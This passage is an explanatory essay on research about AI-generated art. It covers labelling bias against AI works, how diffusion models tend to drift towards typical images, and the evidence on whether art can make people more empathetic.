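In the blog test, Chen and colleagues found that people judged their favourite picture to be human 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human only 54.6% of the time. This pattern may matter more for the Pope's argument than the scores do. It appeared for all 50 pictures and was as strong for AI favourites as for human ones. It also appeared with the poems, where each extra point out of 7 for quality went with an 11.5-point rise in the chance that the reader would call the poem human.

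People with the lowest opinion of AI art were the best at telling it from human art, with 63.9% right. They chose AI pictures as their favourites less often than admirers of AI art did, but 47% still chose one, and four out of five of those believed a person had made it.

People may treat being moved as evidence of a human maker, which Chen and colleagues call the "beauty-is-human" inference. Or they may enjoy a work more because they already suspect a person made it. The data can't separate these explanations, and both could be true. Either way, feeling that somebody's life is behind a picture is a poor guide to whether a person made it.

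### A label experiment in numbers

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, show most clearly how much an authorship label can affect readers' judgments. They used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They had GPT-4 write a rival to each of 30 of his versions in English translation. Then 556 people read pairs of passages and chose the one that better fitted a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. Some saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw swapped labels.

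| Labels | Chose GPT-4's passage | Chose Queneau's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| True | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 38.5% |

GPT-4's passages won 47.8% of the time when labeled correctly and 61.5% of the time when labeled as Queneau's. The words were the same, so the 13.7-point difference comes from the labels.

Readers slightly preferred GPT-4's passages, but true labels were just strong enough to reverse that. GPT-4 got 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. The average, 54.65%, estimates how it would do if the labels cancelled out, and is close to the 55.3% it got without labels. On this estimate, GPT-4's writing put it 4.65 points above an even split, and the labels moved it 6.85 points (half the 13.7-point gap) down when true and up when swapped.

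Some of this may be due to Queneau's fame, because the human label included his name. Participants were also judging how well the passages matched a style, not how much they enjoyed them. But the labels influenced 13 AI models even more on the same task (by 34.3 points), and the models still favoured the human label when Haverals and Martin changed it to a plain "Human-authored". The models presumably picked up this prejudice from human writing, rather than by comparing AI art with their own experience of life.

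### How large is the label effect?

The bias against pictures labelled as AI art is usually small to medium, and better generators have not removed it. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche and colleagues randomly labelled paintings as human or AI work, though all were by AI. People rated the paintings labelled as human higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), Horton and colleagues showed 119 people 28 randomly labelled images and found a medium effect (*d* = 0.51), which was largest when people judged how expensive and how skilful a picture was.

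Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with Gemini paintings that people could not identify as AI. Their 65 participants rated the same paintings 5.29 out of 7 on average when they were labelled human and 4.87 when they were labelled AI (*d* = 0.42). This suggests that the effect comes from what people believe about who made a painting and has little to do with its quality.

de Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of many such studies. The label had a small effect on how people perceived a work's visual qualities and on their feelings about it, and a moderate effect on judgements of its meaning. It even made colours seem slightly less vivid, as de Rooij explained to Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*.

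In 2023, Raj, Berg and Seamans reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that disclosing the use of AI had no meaningful effect on how people judged short stories. They then ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people, and in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) they report that disclosure consistently lowered ratings. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

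*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) seems to contradict this. In the study, 254 people each read one of two very short stories by the AI model Claude, and their ratings showed no reliable difference between labels. But the average was 4.72 out of 7 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, a fall of about 4%. That fall is in the same direction as the larger study's and not much smaller, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too few readers to detect an effect of this size. Stories with no label got the lowest average, 4.37, which is harder to reconcile with the larger study. A small penalty for stories labelled as AI is still the most likely conclusion, given how much larger the other study was.

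### Why does the label matter?

**Effort** is part of why people prefer human art. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, readers typically guessed that a story had taken 148 minutes to write if they thought a person had written it, and 6 minutes if they thought an AI had. Those who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more, although they might have guessed longer because they enjoyed it. Bellaiche and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people became less hostile to AI art after watching videos of robots making it.

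In *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to directly change how much effort people thought an AI put into its pictures. They told people that a fictional program, SuperPainter, spent 30 to 40 minutes on each picture. People rated its pictures as more creative and refined than those of an ordinary AI, but liked them no better and still put human artists first. The researchers also told them that SuperPainter had four years of development and 500 million yuan of investment behind it, so people may have expected better pictures as well as more effort.

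**Fear of replacement** can make the bias stronger. Zhang and colleagues told one group that a company wanted an AI model to help its illustrators, and another that the company might use the model to replace them. Both groups then chose between pictures in pairs. The second group chose AI-labelled pictures far less often, a very large effect (*d* = 1.26). But that group had also heard that a good result for the AI could cost artists their jobs, so they may have been trying to protect those jobs without seeing the pictures any differently.

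*Defending humankind*, by Chen and colleagues, reports four experiments with 1,708 people and describes the threat as one to human uniqueness more than to jobs. An AI label made a work seem less creative, and people then felt less awe. The effect was greatest among people who think only humans can be creative. Someone who already agrees with the Pope would therefore probably react more strongly to the label, so such reactions are weak evidence that he is right.

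Authenticity best explains the penalty for fiction, according to Raj and his co-authors. They tried to reduce the penalty by making the AI seem more human, changing a story's point of view, and describing the work as a collaboration, but none of these worked reliably. Many ordinary readers evidently hold something like the Pope's view that art should come from somebody's life, though that view could still be mistaken.

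**Meaning** may connect several of these findings. Wang and colleagues showed one group of students each painting for half a second while they kept a four-digit number in mind. The AI label lowered their ratings by only 0.11 points out of 7. It lowered ratings by 0.45 points in another group, who had at least five seconds and were told to think about what the work meant. In a further experiment, a neutral description of about 30 words beside each painting reduced the label's effect, mainly by making the pictures more interesting. The researchers conclude that people look for an intention behind a picture and give up when they think there isn't one. That is plausible, but they had told the second group to consider the "intended creative meaning", which an AI label puts in doubt.

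The same explanation could apply to how much art moves people. *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence* found that people who believed an AI had made a set of artworks found them less sincere and less moving than did people who believed a human had made them. The difference in beauty was less clear. *Being moved by modern abstract art*, which did not study AI, found that people were more moved by a painting when they saw meaning in it or connected it with their own lives. Three quarters of them named colour as a cause, but colour did not predict how moved they were. If an AI label discourages people from looking for meaning, it would remove much of what moves them. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this idea. People in their study paid more attention to the emotions in pictures labelled as human-made, but the researchers found this only after their planned comparison had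 failed, so others need to confirm it.

General dislike of machines doesn't fully explain how people respond to AI art. When Zhang and colleagues asked 102 students to rate practical uses for new materials, the AI label made no significant difference. People seem to want something from a painting that they don't need from practical ideas.

### How far can these results be trusted?

Almost all the picture experiments use screens, and some use very small images. Van Hees and colleagues showed each work at 200 by 200 pixels. At that size, nobody could see the flat brushstrokes that experts noticed in Midjourney's imitations. The problem is greater for art like the triennial's. A photograph of Jeremy Frey's ash basket or Sidival Fila's stitched cloth leaves out most of the object, and a test on a laptop could not include the dripping ceiling in Milan. The results are most reliable for digital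 pictures, which people normally see on screens.

People also chose which AI works to include. The organiser of the blog test removed pictures with obvious faults such as deformed hands. Van Hees and colleagues picked the DALL-E 2 images that best resembled each artist's style, and for their label experiments Wang and colleagues kept only paintings that people had failed to identify. Someone scrolling through social media sees much worse AI pictures than these and would probably recognise more of them. Researchers select the human works too, often avoiding famous ones that people might know.

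The participants were mostly students, people paid to take part online, and readers of one blog. Several studies tested artists or trained writers, but almost none tested curators, who decide what galleries show. Nearly all the tests used single works or short passages, so they can't show whether AI makes artworks more alike or whether readers would enjoy a whole AI novel.

The labels are often unrealistic. De Rooij points out that many experiments present AI as an artist working alone, while real artists mostly use it as a material. Marta's picture of the empty chair would fit neither "human" nor "AI". But Raj and his co-authors found a penalty for writing that a person had produced with AI's help, so her picture might still be penalized under a more accurate label.

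Finally, the results may go out of date. GPT-4 was no longer the most advanced model by the time Haverals and Martin finished their experiments, and the studies de Rooij combined end in September 2024. The label effect could also fade as people get used to AI. It was weaker among younger people, and weaker in laboratories and galleries than online. De Rooij compares it to early hostility to photography. He has funding to study the effect in more realistic settings, such as galleries and museums, and expected the first results in late 2026.

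## Does AI make art more alike?

AI often makes art more alike when many people use the same tool in the same way. Each story or picture tends to get better ratings, but the whole set becomes less varied. Some ways of working with AI preserve variety, though, and artists who use image generators have made a larger number of unusual works, mainly because they make more works overall.

In his October speech, Leo XIV warned of homogenisation and described machine images as the product of statistical calculation from other people's work. That is a fair description of an image generator, and much of the sameness comes from how the calculation is done.

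### How an image generator works

The generators in most of this research are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Developers train them on a huge collection of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. They add a known amount of random speckle, called noise, to a picture, then give a neural network the noisy picture and its caption and have it estimate the added noise. They adjust the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times, with noise ranging from light to heavy enough to hide the picture completely.

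To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, taking the user's prompt into account, and the program removes a little of it. After a few dozen rounds, a picture remains. Broad shapes appear first and fine detail last. A different starting noise gives a different picture, even with the same prompt.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that a diffusion model with the lowest possible training error could only reproduce its training images. Real models don't reach that minimum. The small ones they studied work out each part of a picture from a limited area around it, so they can combine patches from different training images. Their theory accurately predicts individual outputs, including pictures far from anything in the training set.

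Other details of a generator's design also affect whether it copies its training images. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) compared several networks trained on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. One that took in too large an area of the image at once produced exact copies. Another produced realistic faces that matched no photograph, and a third produced blurs. Copying is a greater risk with small training sets, but in *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025), Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues reduced it without making the images worse. They did this by changing how the network learns the early, high-noise steps.

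### Why the results drift towards the typical

The training objective favours common things only about as much as the collection does. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pictures captioned "dog" show retrievers and 100 show whippets. Under heavy noise, the guess with the smallest average error is a blend of all the dogs that could be underneath, which looks mostly like a retriever. As the noise clears, the picture settles on one breed, and a well-trained model should produce a whippet about one time in ten. But if a thousand people who would each have drawn a dog they knew use the model instead, most of them will get retrievers.

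Default settings can exaggerate this. Many generators make two estimates at each step, one using the prompt and one ignoring it, and then push the result further in the direction of the prompt:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + *g* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

If *g* is 1, the program uses the estimate made with the prompt. The default *g* in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator, is 7.5. Higher values make pictures match the prompt more closely but usually make them less varied.

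After the first round of training, developers typically train the model further on a smaller set of carefully chosen pictures and then on people's preferences, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). For the last stage, people compare pairs of pictures, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the generator until the second model scores its pictures highly. If a stormy sunset scores 8.0 and a grey drizzle 7.9, and nothing rewards variety, the generator gets the highest score by producing sunsets every time, even though people liked the drizzle almost as much.

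Developers usually limit how far this goes, but it still happens. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a tuned generator producing an oily, overworked image when asked for minimalism. Tuning can have other aims, though. Developers of *Mage-Flow* (2026), a recent generator, used it to improve lettering, composition and how closely images follow the prompt.

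Users' prompts also contribute to the similarity. A vague prompt leaves most decisions to the model, and *POET* (2025) notes that pictures from a single prompt often share the same kinds of people, backgrounds and locations. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that quite different prompts could all produce nearly the same picture when the generator did not recognise them. One recurring image showed a figure the researchers named "Lady-Birdhead". *Patterns of Creativity* (2024) suggests that people also choose similar topics and wording for their prompts, which would make pictures more alike even if the model's output were perfectly varied.

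### Measuring how alike works are

Researchers usually use a neural network to turn each work into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar works get similar lists. They then average the distances between all pairs of works. A common measure is cosine distance, which treats each list as an arrow. The distance is 0 when two arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

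A simpler example uses one number per work. Four painters each paint a harbour, and we place the pictures on a scale from 0 (bare) to 10 (crowded). The painters then try again with suggestions from the same AI system, whose typical harbour is at 5, and each new picture lands halfway between the painter's first one and 5. Viewers also rate every picture out of 10.

| Painter | Position alone | Position with AI | Rating alone | Rating with AI |
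|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Chloe | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Dev | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

With AI, every rating goes up, and the average rises from 5.25 to 6.5. But the average gap across the six pairs of pictures falls from 4.67 to 2.33. The painters have no reason to stop using the system, and they couldn't tell that the pictures had become more alike by looking only at their own.

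A set of works could become more alike on average while the most unusual one became even more unusual. The embedding may also miss differences that people care about, since two pictures of a lighthouse can get similar numbers even if one is a joke about the other.

### What happened to stories and pictures

Most later work cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI.

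Access to five AI ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%. Usefulness included whether a publisher might develop the story. Less creative writers gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing. Stories also became more similar to others in their group, by 0.87 points out of 100 with one idea and 0.72 with five. Similarity scores for unaided stories covered a range of only 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range. The stories were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas, which suggests that writers stuck to those ideas.

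In the same year, Zhou and Lee studied artists outside the laboratory in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*. Using over 4 million works from an art-sharing website, they compared about 5,800 known users of image generators with artists who had not adopted them. Adopters' output rose by 25% over time. Six months after adoption, about 3% of views of their work led to a "favourite", up from 2% before. Their subjects became less novel on average, although the most novel subjects became slightly more so. Their visual style became less novel both on average and among the most novel works.

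Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) reported more encouraging results in the follow-up, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, which covered 31,076 creators of digital art from August 2021 to December 2023. They described the subject of each work in words, converted the descriptions into numbers, and drew a boundary around all the ideas in each group. Works on the boundary counted as new. On average, AI users contributed about 2.2% more new works than similar artists who did not use AI, because they made more works overall. When Zhou and colleagues assumed that both groups had made the same number of works, the AI users contributed 2.1% fewer new ones.

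Over time, the boundary works also came from a wider group of AI users. The top tenth of these users made nearly 35% of them before image generators arrived, and their share first grew after Midjourney was released. It began to fall only after the release of an open version of Stable Diffusion, which artists could retrain and control in detail, and was about 23% by late 2023. But the study covers hobbyists and, by design, does not measure how pictures look, so it does not contradict the earlier finding that visual styles narrowed.

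### The effect of how people use AI

The most recent large experiment shows that how people and AI divide the work affects how alike the results are. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,200 very short stories and 2,200 creative hypotheses under eleven arrangements. One task was to explain why the stars might be vanishing one by one. People suggested that an artist was erasing them from an illusion, that a cloud was in the way, or that aliens were draining their energy. The AI's answers were a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of something like dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

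Variety fell most when people copied the AI's answer, which also raised quality the most. When the AI supplied ideas and people did the writing, variety was slightly lower than without AI for stories but higher for hypotheses. It was lower when people supplied the ideas and the AI did the writing.

This partly supports Doshi and Hauser on stories, but it conflicts with a research synthesis cited in *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026). The synthesis found that AI reduces variety when it supplies the ideas, but much less when it refines people's own. The findings may differ because of how much the AI rewrites. If the final stage matters most, image generators are a particular concern, because the program nearly always makes the finished picture.

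Nguyen and colleagues also give a formula for what happens as AI use spreads. Let *x* be the share of people using AI. Let *H* be the average distance between two unaided works, *A* the distance between two AI-assisted works, and *B* the distance between one of each:

variety = (1 − *x*)² *H* + *x*² *A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) *B*

This is the expected distance between two works picked at random. Suppose *H* and *B* are 10 and *A* is 4. Variety is 8.5 when half the people use AI and 4 when everyone does, so the second half of the adopters reduce variety three times as much as the first. If AI-assisted works differ more from unaided ones, so that *B* is 12, variety rises to 10.4 when a fifth of people use AI and falls below 10 only when more than two fifths do. A new tool could therefore make art more varied at first and less varied later. Several of the curves in the experiment peaked at partial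 adoption, though the researchers simulated adoption by mixing works from different groups and did not observe people taking up AI.

Other research has mostly found similar results. In work summarised by *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) reports that working with AI may narrow the range of ideas, and that people who do so tend to produce more uniform work in some settings.

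Boussioux and colleagues studied 73 websites that graduate students built for different businesses with the same AI tool. The students knew that their grade depended partly on avoiding "generic AI aesthetics". Even so, 64 of the sites fell into six visual types, although other reasonable settings for the analysis gave three to twelve. The study found no link between how satisfied students were with a site and how distinctive it was. It had no comparison group working without AI, so the tool may not have caused the resemblance.

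### Loops that run without people

AI images become most alike when nobody intervenes. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had Stable Diffusion XL make a picture, a second model describe it in up to 50 words, and the first model make another picture from that description. They repeated this 100 times per run, and ran each of 100 deliberately varied starting prompts at seven levels of randomness in the descriptions, for 700 runs in total.

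One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. The pictures turned into people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room. The runs ended in about a dozen stock motifs, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night, which Hintze and colleagues call "visual elevator music". Most of the convergence happened within about 20 rounds. Increasing the randomness or swapping in other models did not prevent it.

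This is likely because a 50-word description leaves out most of a picture. The generator fills the gaps with something typical, and the next description includes those additions as part of the scene. Hintze also blames the training pictures, saying in Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* that what they have in common is "what we take pictures of".

The exact number of motifs means little because the researchers' method divides any collection into groups. It found 12 across all the runs but usually 15 to 20 within a single level of randomness. Some groups are also broad, such as landscapes and animals in dramatic light. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), a separate loop study, found that successive pictures quickly became similar. This shows that each run stabilized, but not that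 different runs ended in the same place.

Few artists work this way, and those who do may want the drift. *Mimesis and Machinic Agency* (Negueruela del Castillo, Neri and Ballesteros Zapata, 2024) cites a 2017 video installation by Jake Elwes as an early example of such a loop. A slower loop, in which developers keep training new models on the output of old ones, is more worrying. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that this can make the pictures blurrier and more uniform. Adding fresh material from outside can help prevent it.

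### Sameness before generative AI

People also drift towards the familiar. In the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, published in 1932, each person retold a story from memory to the next, and the story gradually lost its odd details and came to fit what the tellers expected. Hintze and colleagues note the resemblance to their loops, but add that people who can respond to one another keep more variety.

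Markets and shared tools also tend to make designs more alike. Boussioux and colleagues cite a study of websites from 2003 to 2019, which found that sites became more similar after 2007, partly because designers used the same code libraries and adapted pages to phones. They also cite evidence that buyers prefer typical designs at first sight and come to prefer unusual ones only after seeing them repeatedly. A company that wants quick sales therefore has a reason to choose typical designs, with or without AI.

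Something similar happened in chess with an older kind of AI. A study of 52,000 players, described in *AI and jobs* (2025), found that they improved with feedback from analysis software but converged on similar openings. Generative AI is probably speeding up a familiar process, but no study cited here measures how much of the sameness in today's art it has caused.

### Can AI make art more varied?

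Developers can make AI output more varied. One method groups similar pictures during tuning and rewards those in small groups. It raised a standard diversity score by 13% to 18% with no loss of quality, according to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026). *It's Never Too Late* (2026) chooses better starting noise without changing the trained model. When people compared grids of four pictures, they most often picked that method's grids as more varied. Nguyen and colleagues also increased variety in most setups by using five language models and many invented personas instead of a single model.

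*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some language models give answers that are too varied, while others give answers that are too uniform, and that further training can correct either problem. These remedies show that sameness is partly a design choice. But most users will never change the starting noise, so how alike their results are depends largely on the defaults companies choose.

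Artists can also push a model away from what its makers intended. *Aesthetics and neural network image representations* describes altering the internal numbers of a network built to produce realistic photographs. Many of the resulting images began to look like artistic renderings, and some resembled symbols, though no one had asked for these looks in a prompt.

### Is any of it new?

Leo's remark that powerful tools "merely return what already exists" was about search engines, which find pages that somebody has already published. Taken literally, the remark would be false of an image generator, which makes a file that did not exist before.

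AI can also produce new things of great importance. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She said the proof read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", which suggests she found it unusual.

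AI can explore strange ideas more easily in mathematics than in art, because a computer can check a proof and the system can discard ideas that fail. Nobody has a comparable test for pictures. The nearest substitute is a score for popular taste, and using such scores is one of the things that makes pictures more alike.

In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, 255 people rated pictures for creativity. They rated visual artists' pictures highest and pictures that the AI made with little human guidance lowest. With more guidance, the AI's pictures were rated close to those by people without art training. Creativity is different from appeal, and people could easily like a polished sunset but rate it as uncreative.

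A work can also be new without being original in a way that matters to art. A random pattern of dots, for example, is almost certainly new but need not interest anyone. Originality doesn't require new parts, either. Zhou and colleagues admit that their measure could miss something like Picasso's combination of Western and African art, because it would lie between existing ideas rather than beyond them. So we can't tell whether an image generator's work is original just from knowing that it recombines what it learned from other people's pictures. Someone still has to see what is worth keeping in a particular combination, and so far people have usually done this.

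## Can art teach empathy, and does simulated empathy count?

Art can probably make people slightly more empathetic, at least for a while. The evidence is better for fiction, theatre and school arts programmes than for looking at pictures, and few researchers have checked whether people treat others better afterwards. AI can write replies that people rate as more compassionate than human ones, but people value the same words less when they think an AI wrote them. Neither finding shows whether an AI can feel empathy.

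### The cardinal's "school of empathy"

In the essay that the Holy See Press Office published on 7 August 2026, Tolentino argues that we need the same patience with people as we do with a work of art. He thinks the important moment in a relationship comes when we stop seeing somebody in terms of their usefulness. The triennial can therefore fairly present itself as a "school of empathy", because it deepens the perception and feeling we need in everyday relationships. Boston College similarly says that people can exercise and cultivate empathy through art.

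Psychologists would call this a claim about transfer, the idea that practising one skill improves another. Practising the piano, for example, may not improve someone's typing. Tolentino offers no evidence that patience with a sculpture becomes patience with a difficult colleague. That is normal in an essay of this kind, but experiments can test his claim.

Some of what he means by empathy is harder to test. He calls the cooperation between seven universities "institutional empathy", and says that a workplace with empathy becomes a place of recognition and not just of productivity. Here he seems to use the word for good will in general. He is much more precise about where the idea comes from.

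### Lipps, Stein and another person's pain

As Tolentino explains, "empathy" began as a term in aesthetics. In 1873, the German philosopher Robert Vischer used *Einfühlung* ("feeling into") to describe how an imaginative viewer enters into a work of art. Theodor Lipps then made the idea central to the study of how we understand other people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The psychologist Edward Titchener translated the word into English as "empathy" in 1909.

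Lipps thought that a stone column seems to strain upwards because we lend it our own sense of effort. Similarly, when we watch an acrobat on a high wire, we inwardly imitate his movements and feel the tension as if it were in him. When we see a sad face, we have an impulse to copy it, which calls up sadness we have felt before, and we attribute that sadness to the other person. Tolentino repeats the standard objection that, on this theory, we only ever find ourselves in other people.

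Edith Stein developed an alternative in her doctoral dissertation, completed in 1916. She published part of it in 1917 as *On the Problem of Empathy*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edith Stein*. The Church now honours her as a saint, but she came from a Jewish family and did not become a Catholic until 1922, so her argument does not draw on Catholic doctrine.

Stein begins with an example in which a friend tells me that he has lost his brother. I become aware of his pain, but it is unclear what sort of awareness this is. I can see his pale face from the left or the right, but I can't see the pain itself from any angle. I also don't feel the pain firsthand, as I would if my own brother had died.

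Stein finds a partial model of empathy in memory. She calls an experience "primordial" if somebody is having it first-hand. When I remember a childhood joy, my remembering is primordial, but the joy is not, because I am no longer feeling it. Similarly, when I empathize with a grieving friend, my awareness of his grief is a first-hand experience of mine, but the grief is his. The difference is that the remembered joy was once mine, whereas his grief never was.

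She also describes three stages of empathy, though people often stop at the first. I first see the grief in my friend's face. If I try to understand it, I stop looking at him and turn with him towards his brother's death. Then I face his grief again, with a better idea of what it is like for him.

This gives Stein two replies to Lipps. First, she says I am only "with" the acrobat, not one with him. I may forget myself while I watch, but that is different from merging with him. Second, if imitating a sad face makes me sad, I have a sadness of my own, much as one crying baby sets off another. Imitation may explain how moods spread, but it doesn't explain how I know that the sadness is yours. Scholars still disagree about whether she was fair to Lipps, and at least one has argued that he did not confuse empathy with a feeling of oneness.

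Tolentino summarises Stein accurately, but Stein's account fits people better than art. Lisa Elmaleh's photographs in Boston show real asylum seekers, so a visitor can try to grasp their fear as theirs. An abstract piece made from old cloth has no fear or grief to grasp. The visitor might empathise with the artist who stitched it but, with no face or voice to go on, might only be projecting. Lipps's theory can account for this, since he developed it partly to explain why we find feeling in things that have none. Tolentino rejects projection as an account of how we understand people, but he may need some of it to explain how we respond to art.

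### What the encyclical says about empathy

Tolentino writes that Leo encourages universities to make empathy the tool of their daily life, but neither of the two paragraphs Tolentino cites from *Magnifica Humanitas* mentions empathy in the English text.

In paragraph 137, Leo XIV says that the main challenge for universities is to integrate knowledge. Students need to connect what they learn so they can grasp complexity, and they need the skills to check facts. Tolentino quotes only the words about complexity and adds that empathy makes this possible. In paragraph 72, Leo wants governments to set fair rules so that universities, schools, religious bodies and local communities can help decide questions about employment, public services and data. Tolentino presents taking part in these decisions as something empathy allows a university to do.

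In the organisers' summary, as printed in El Pregonero's *Trienal de Arte de las Universidades Católicas* (2026), Leo encourages universities to interpret today's complex challenges creatively and to help make society fairer and more fraternal. One could argue, as the cardinal does, that people need empathy for both tasks, but the summary does not go that far.

When Leo mentions empathy in his discussion of AI, he mostly treats it as something machines can imitate. He makes that point about chatbots in paragraphs 99 and 100. Paragraph 103 concerns algorithms that decide who deserves a loan, a job or a benefit. Leo says that when nobody answers for such decisions, we lose "not just empathy", which "can, after all, be simulated", but also political responsibility. He wants compassion, mercy and forgiveness to be "real political actions" rather than appearances, so software that refuses a loan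 in a sympathetic tone would not satisfy him.

In paragraph 114, Leo also says that people learn to care for one another through lived experience, though he does not connect this with exhibitions. His examples are reading stories to a child, keeping an elderly person company and making a home welcoming. He says such gestures "train us to recognize others as persons worthy of attention". Only reading stories involves anything like art, and there the training seems to come from the act of reading to someone.

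### Does reading fiction make people more empathetic?

Most experiments on art and empathy have used fiction, because researchers can give participants a short story more easily than a sculpture.

In *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, the psychologists David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano (2013) reported five experiments. In the first, 86 people read either literary fiction, such as a Chekhov story, or non-fiction, such as an article about the potato. They then looked at 36 photographs of actors' eyes and chose which of four words best described what each person was thinking or feeling. The fiction readers got about two more right on average. Other experiments suggested that literary fiction also had an advantage over popular fiction.

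The finding became famous and then did badly in replications. In 2016, three research groups led by Maria Eugenia Panero pooled results from 792 people and found that those who had read a literary passage did no better than those who had read popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing. Kidd and Castano objected that some participants had spent too little time on the text to have read it. But in 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Kidd and Castano's first experiment was one of eight that did not replicate, even with several times as many participants. Kidd and Castano's own later replications gave mixed results.

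Reading a single passage may have very little effect, which would explain why some experiments detect it and others don't. David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir combined 14 experiments in *Fiction Reading Has a Small Positive Impact on Social Cognition* (2018) and found that fiction raised scores on social cognition tests by about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with non-fiction or no reading. At that size, a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Lena Wimmer and colleagues (2024) found almost the same figure, 0.14, in a larger analysis that also covered other mental abilities.

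People who have read a lot of fiction also tend to do slightly better on tests of understanding others. This might come from years of practice, or people who are interested in other minds might read more novels. Verbal ability might also explain part of the link, because the eyes test requires people to know words such as "aghast" and "despondent". Wimmer and colleagues found that lifetime reading was more strongly linked to verbal skills than to empathy.

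These tests also measure only one part of empathy, which is understanding what somebody feels. They don't measure whether somebody shares that feeling or cares about the person. A confidence trickster can understand a victim's feelings without caring about the victim, and somebody who scores 30 out of 36 on the eyes test may have no wish to help other people.

P. Matthijs Bal and Martijn Veltkamp (2013) studied concern for others instead, and followed people for a week. In two experiments, Dutch students read part of a Sherlock Holmes story or of José Saramago's novel *Blindness*, while others read newspaper articles. The students who became absorbed in the Holmes story described themselves as more empathetic a week later. In both experiments, students who were not absorbed in the fiction described themselves as less empathetic than before. If exhibitions work in the same way, visiting one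 could make a bored student slightly less empathetic.

### Museums, theatres and schools

The best experiment on museum visits took place at Crystal Bridges, an art museum in Arkansas that opened in 2011. More schools wanted free tours than the museum could take, so Jay Greene, Brian Kisida and Daniel Bowen used a lottery to decide which groups went first. They surveyed nearly 11,000 pupils from 123 schools, on average three weeks after the tours, and reported the results in *The Educational Value of Field Trips* (2014).

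The study also measured "historical empathy", the ability to imagine life in another time and place. Pupils reported, for example, whether they try to imagine what the people in a painting are thinking. A single visit raised scores by 6% of a standard deviation, and by 15% among pupils from rural schools. With the average effect, a pupil who had visited the museum would outscore one who had not about 52% of the time. That is impressive for a half-day outing, but a very small change in any one child. The visit also raised tolerance slightly, by 7% of a standard deviation. Pupils who went were more likely to come back with their families, a change in behaviour that doesn't show they became kinder.

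Longer programmes may do more than single visits. Bowen and Kisida (2019) randomly chose which of 42 Houston schools would receive extra arts education, including visits from working artists, performances and trips. By the end of the school year, pupils in the chosen schools scored 8% of a standard deviation higher on a survey of compassion for others, and the share who got into disciplinary trouble was 3.6 percentage points lower. This is probably the closest anyone has come to showing that art changes how people treat one another over several months. But the pupils made and performed art as well as looking at it, and a child can stay out of trouble for reasons unrelated to empathy.

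Some evidence links theatre to generosity. Steve Rathje, Leor Hackel and Jamil Zaki (2021) surveyed 1,622 theatregoers either before or after a play. Those surveyed afterwards reported more empathy for the kinds of people the play was about and gave more to charities connected with it. They donated on the spot, while the play was fresh in their minds.

The evidence that art has a lasting effect on adults' behaviour is mostly correlational. In a survey of 30,476 people in Britain, Julie Van de Vyver and Dominic Abrams (2018) found that those who took part more in the arts were more likely to give to charity and to volunteer two years later. They accounted for income, education and personality, but could not rule out every other difference between people who go to galleries and people who don't.

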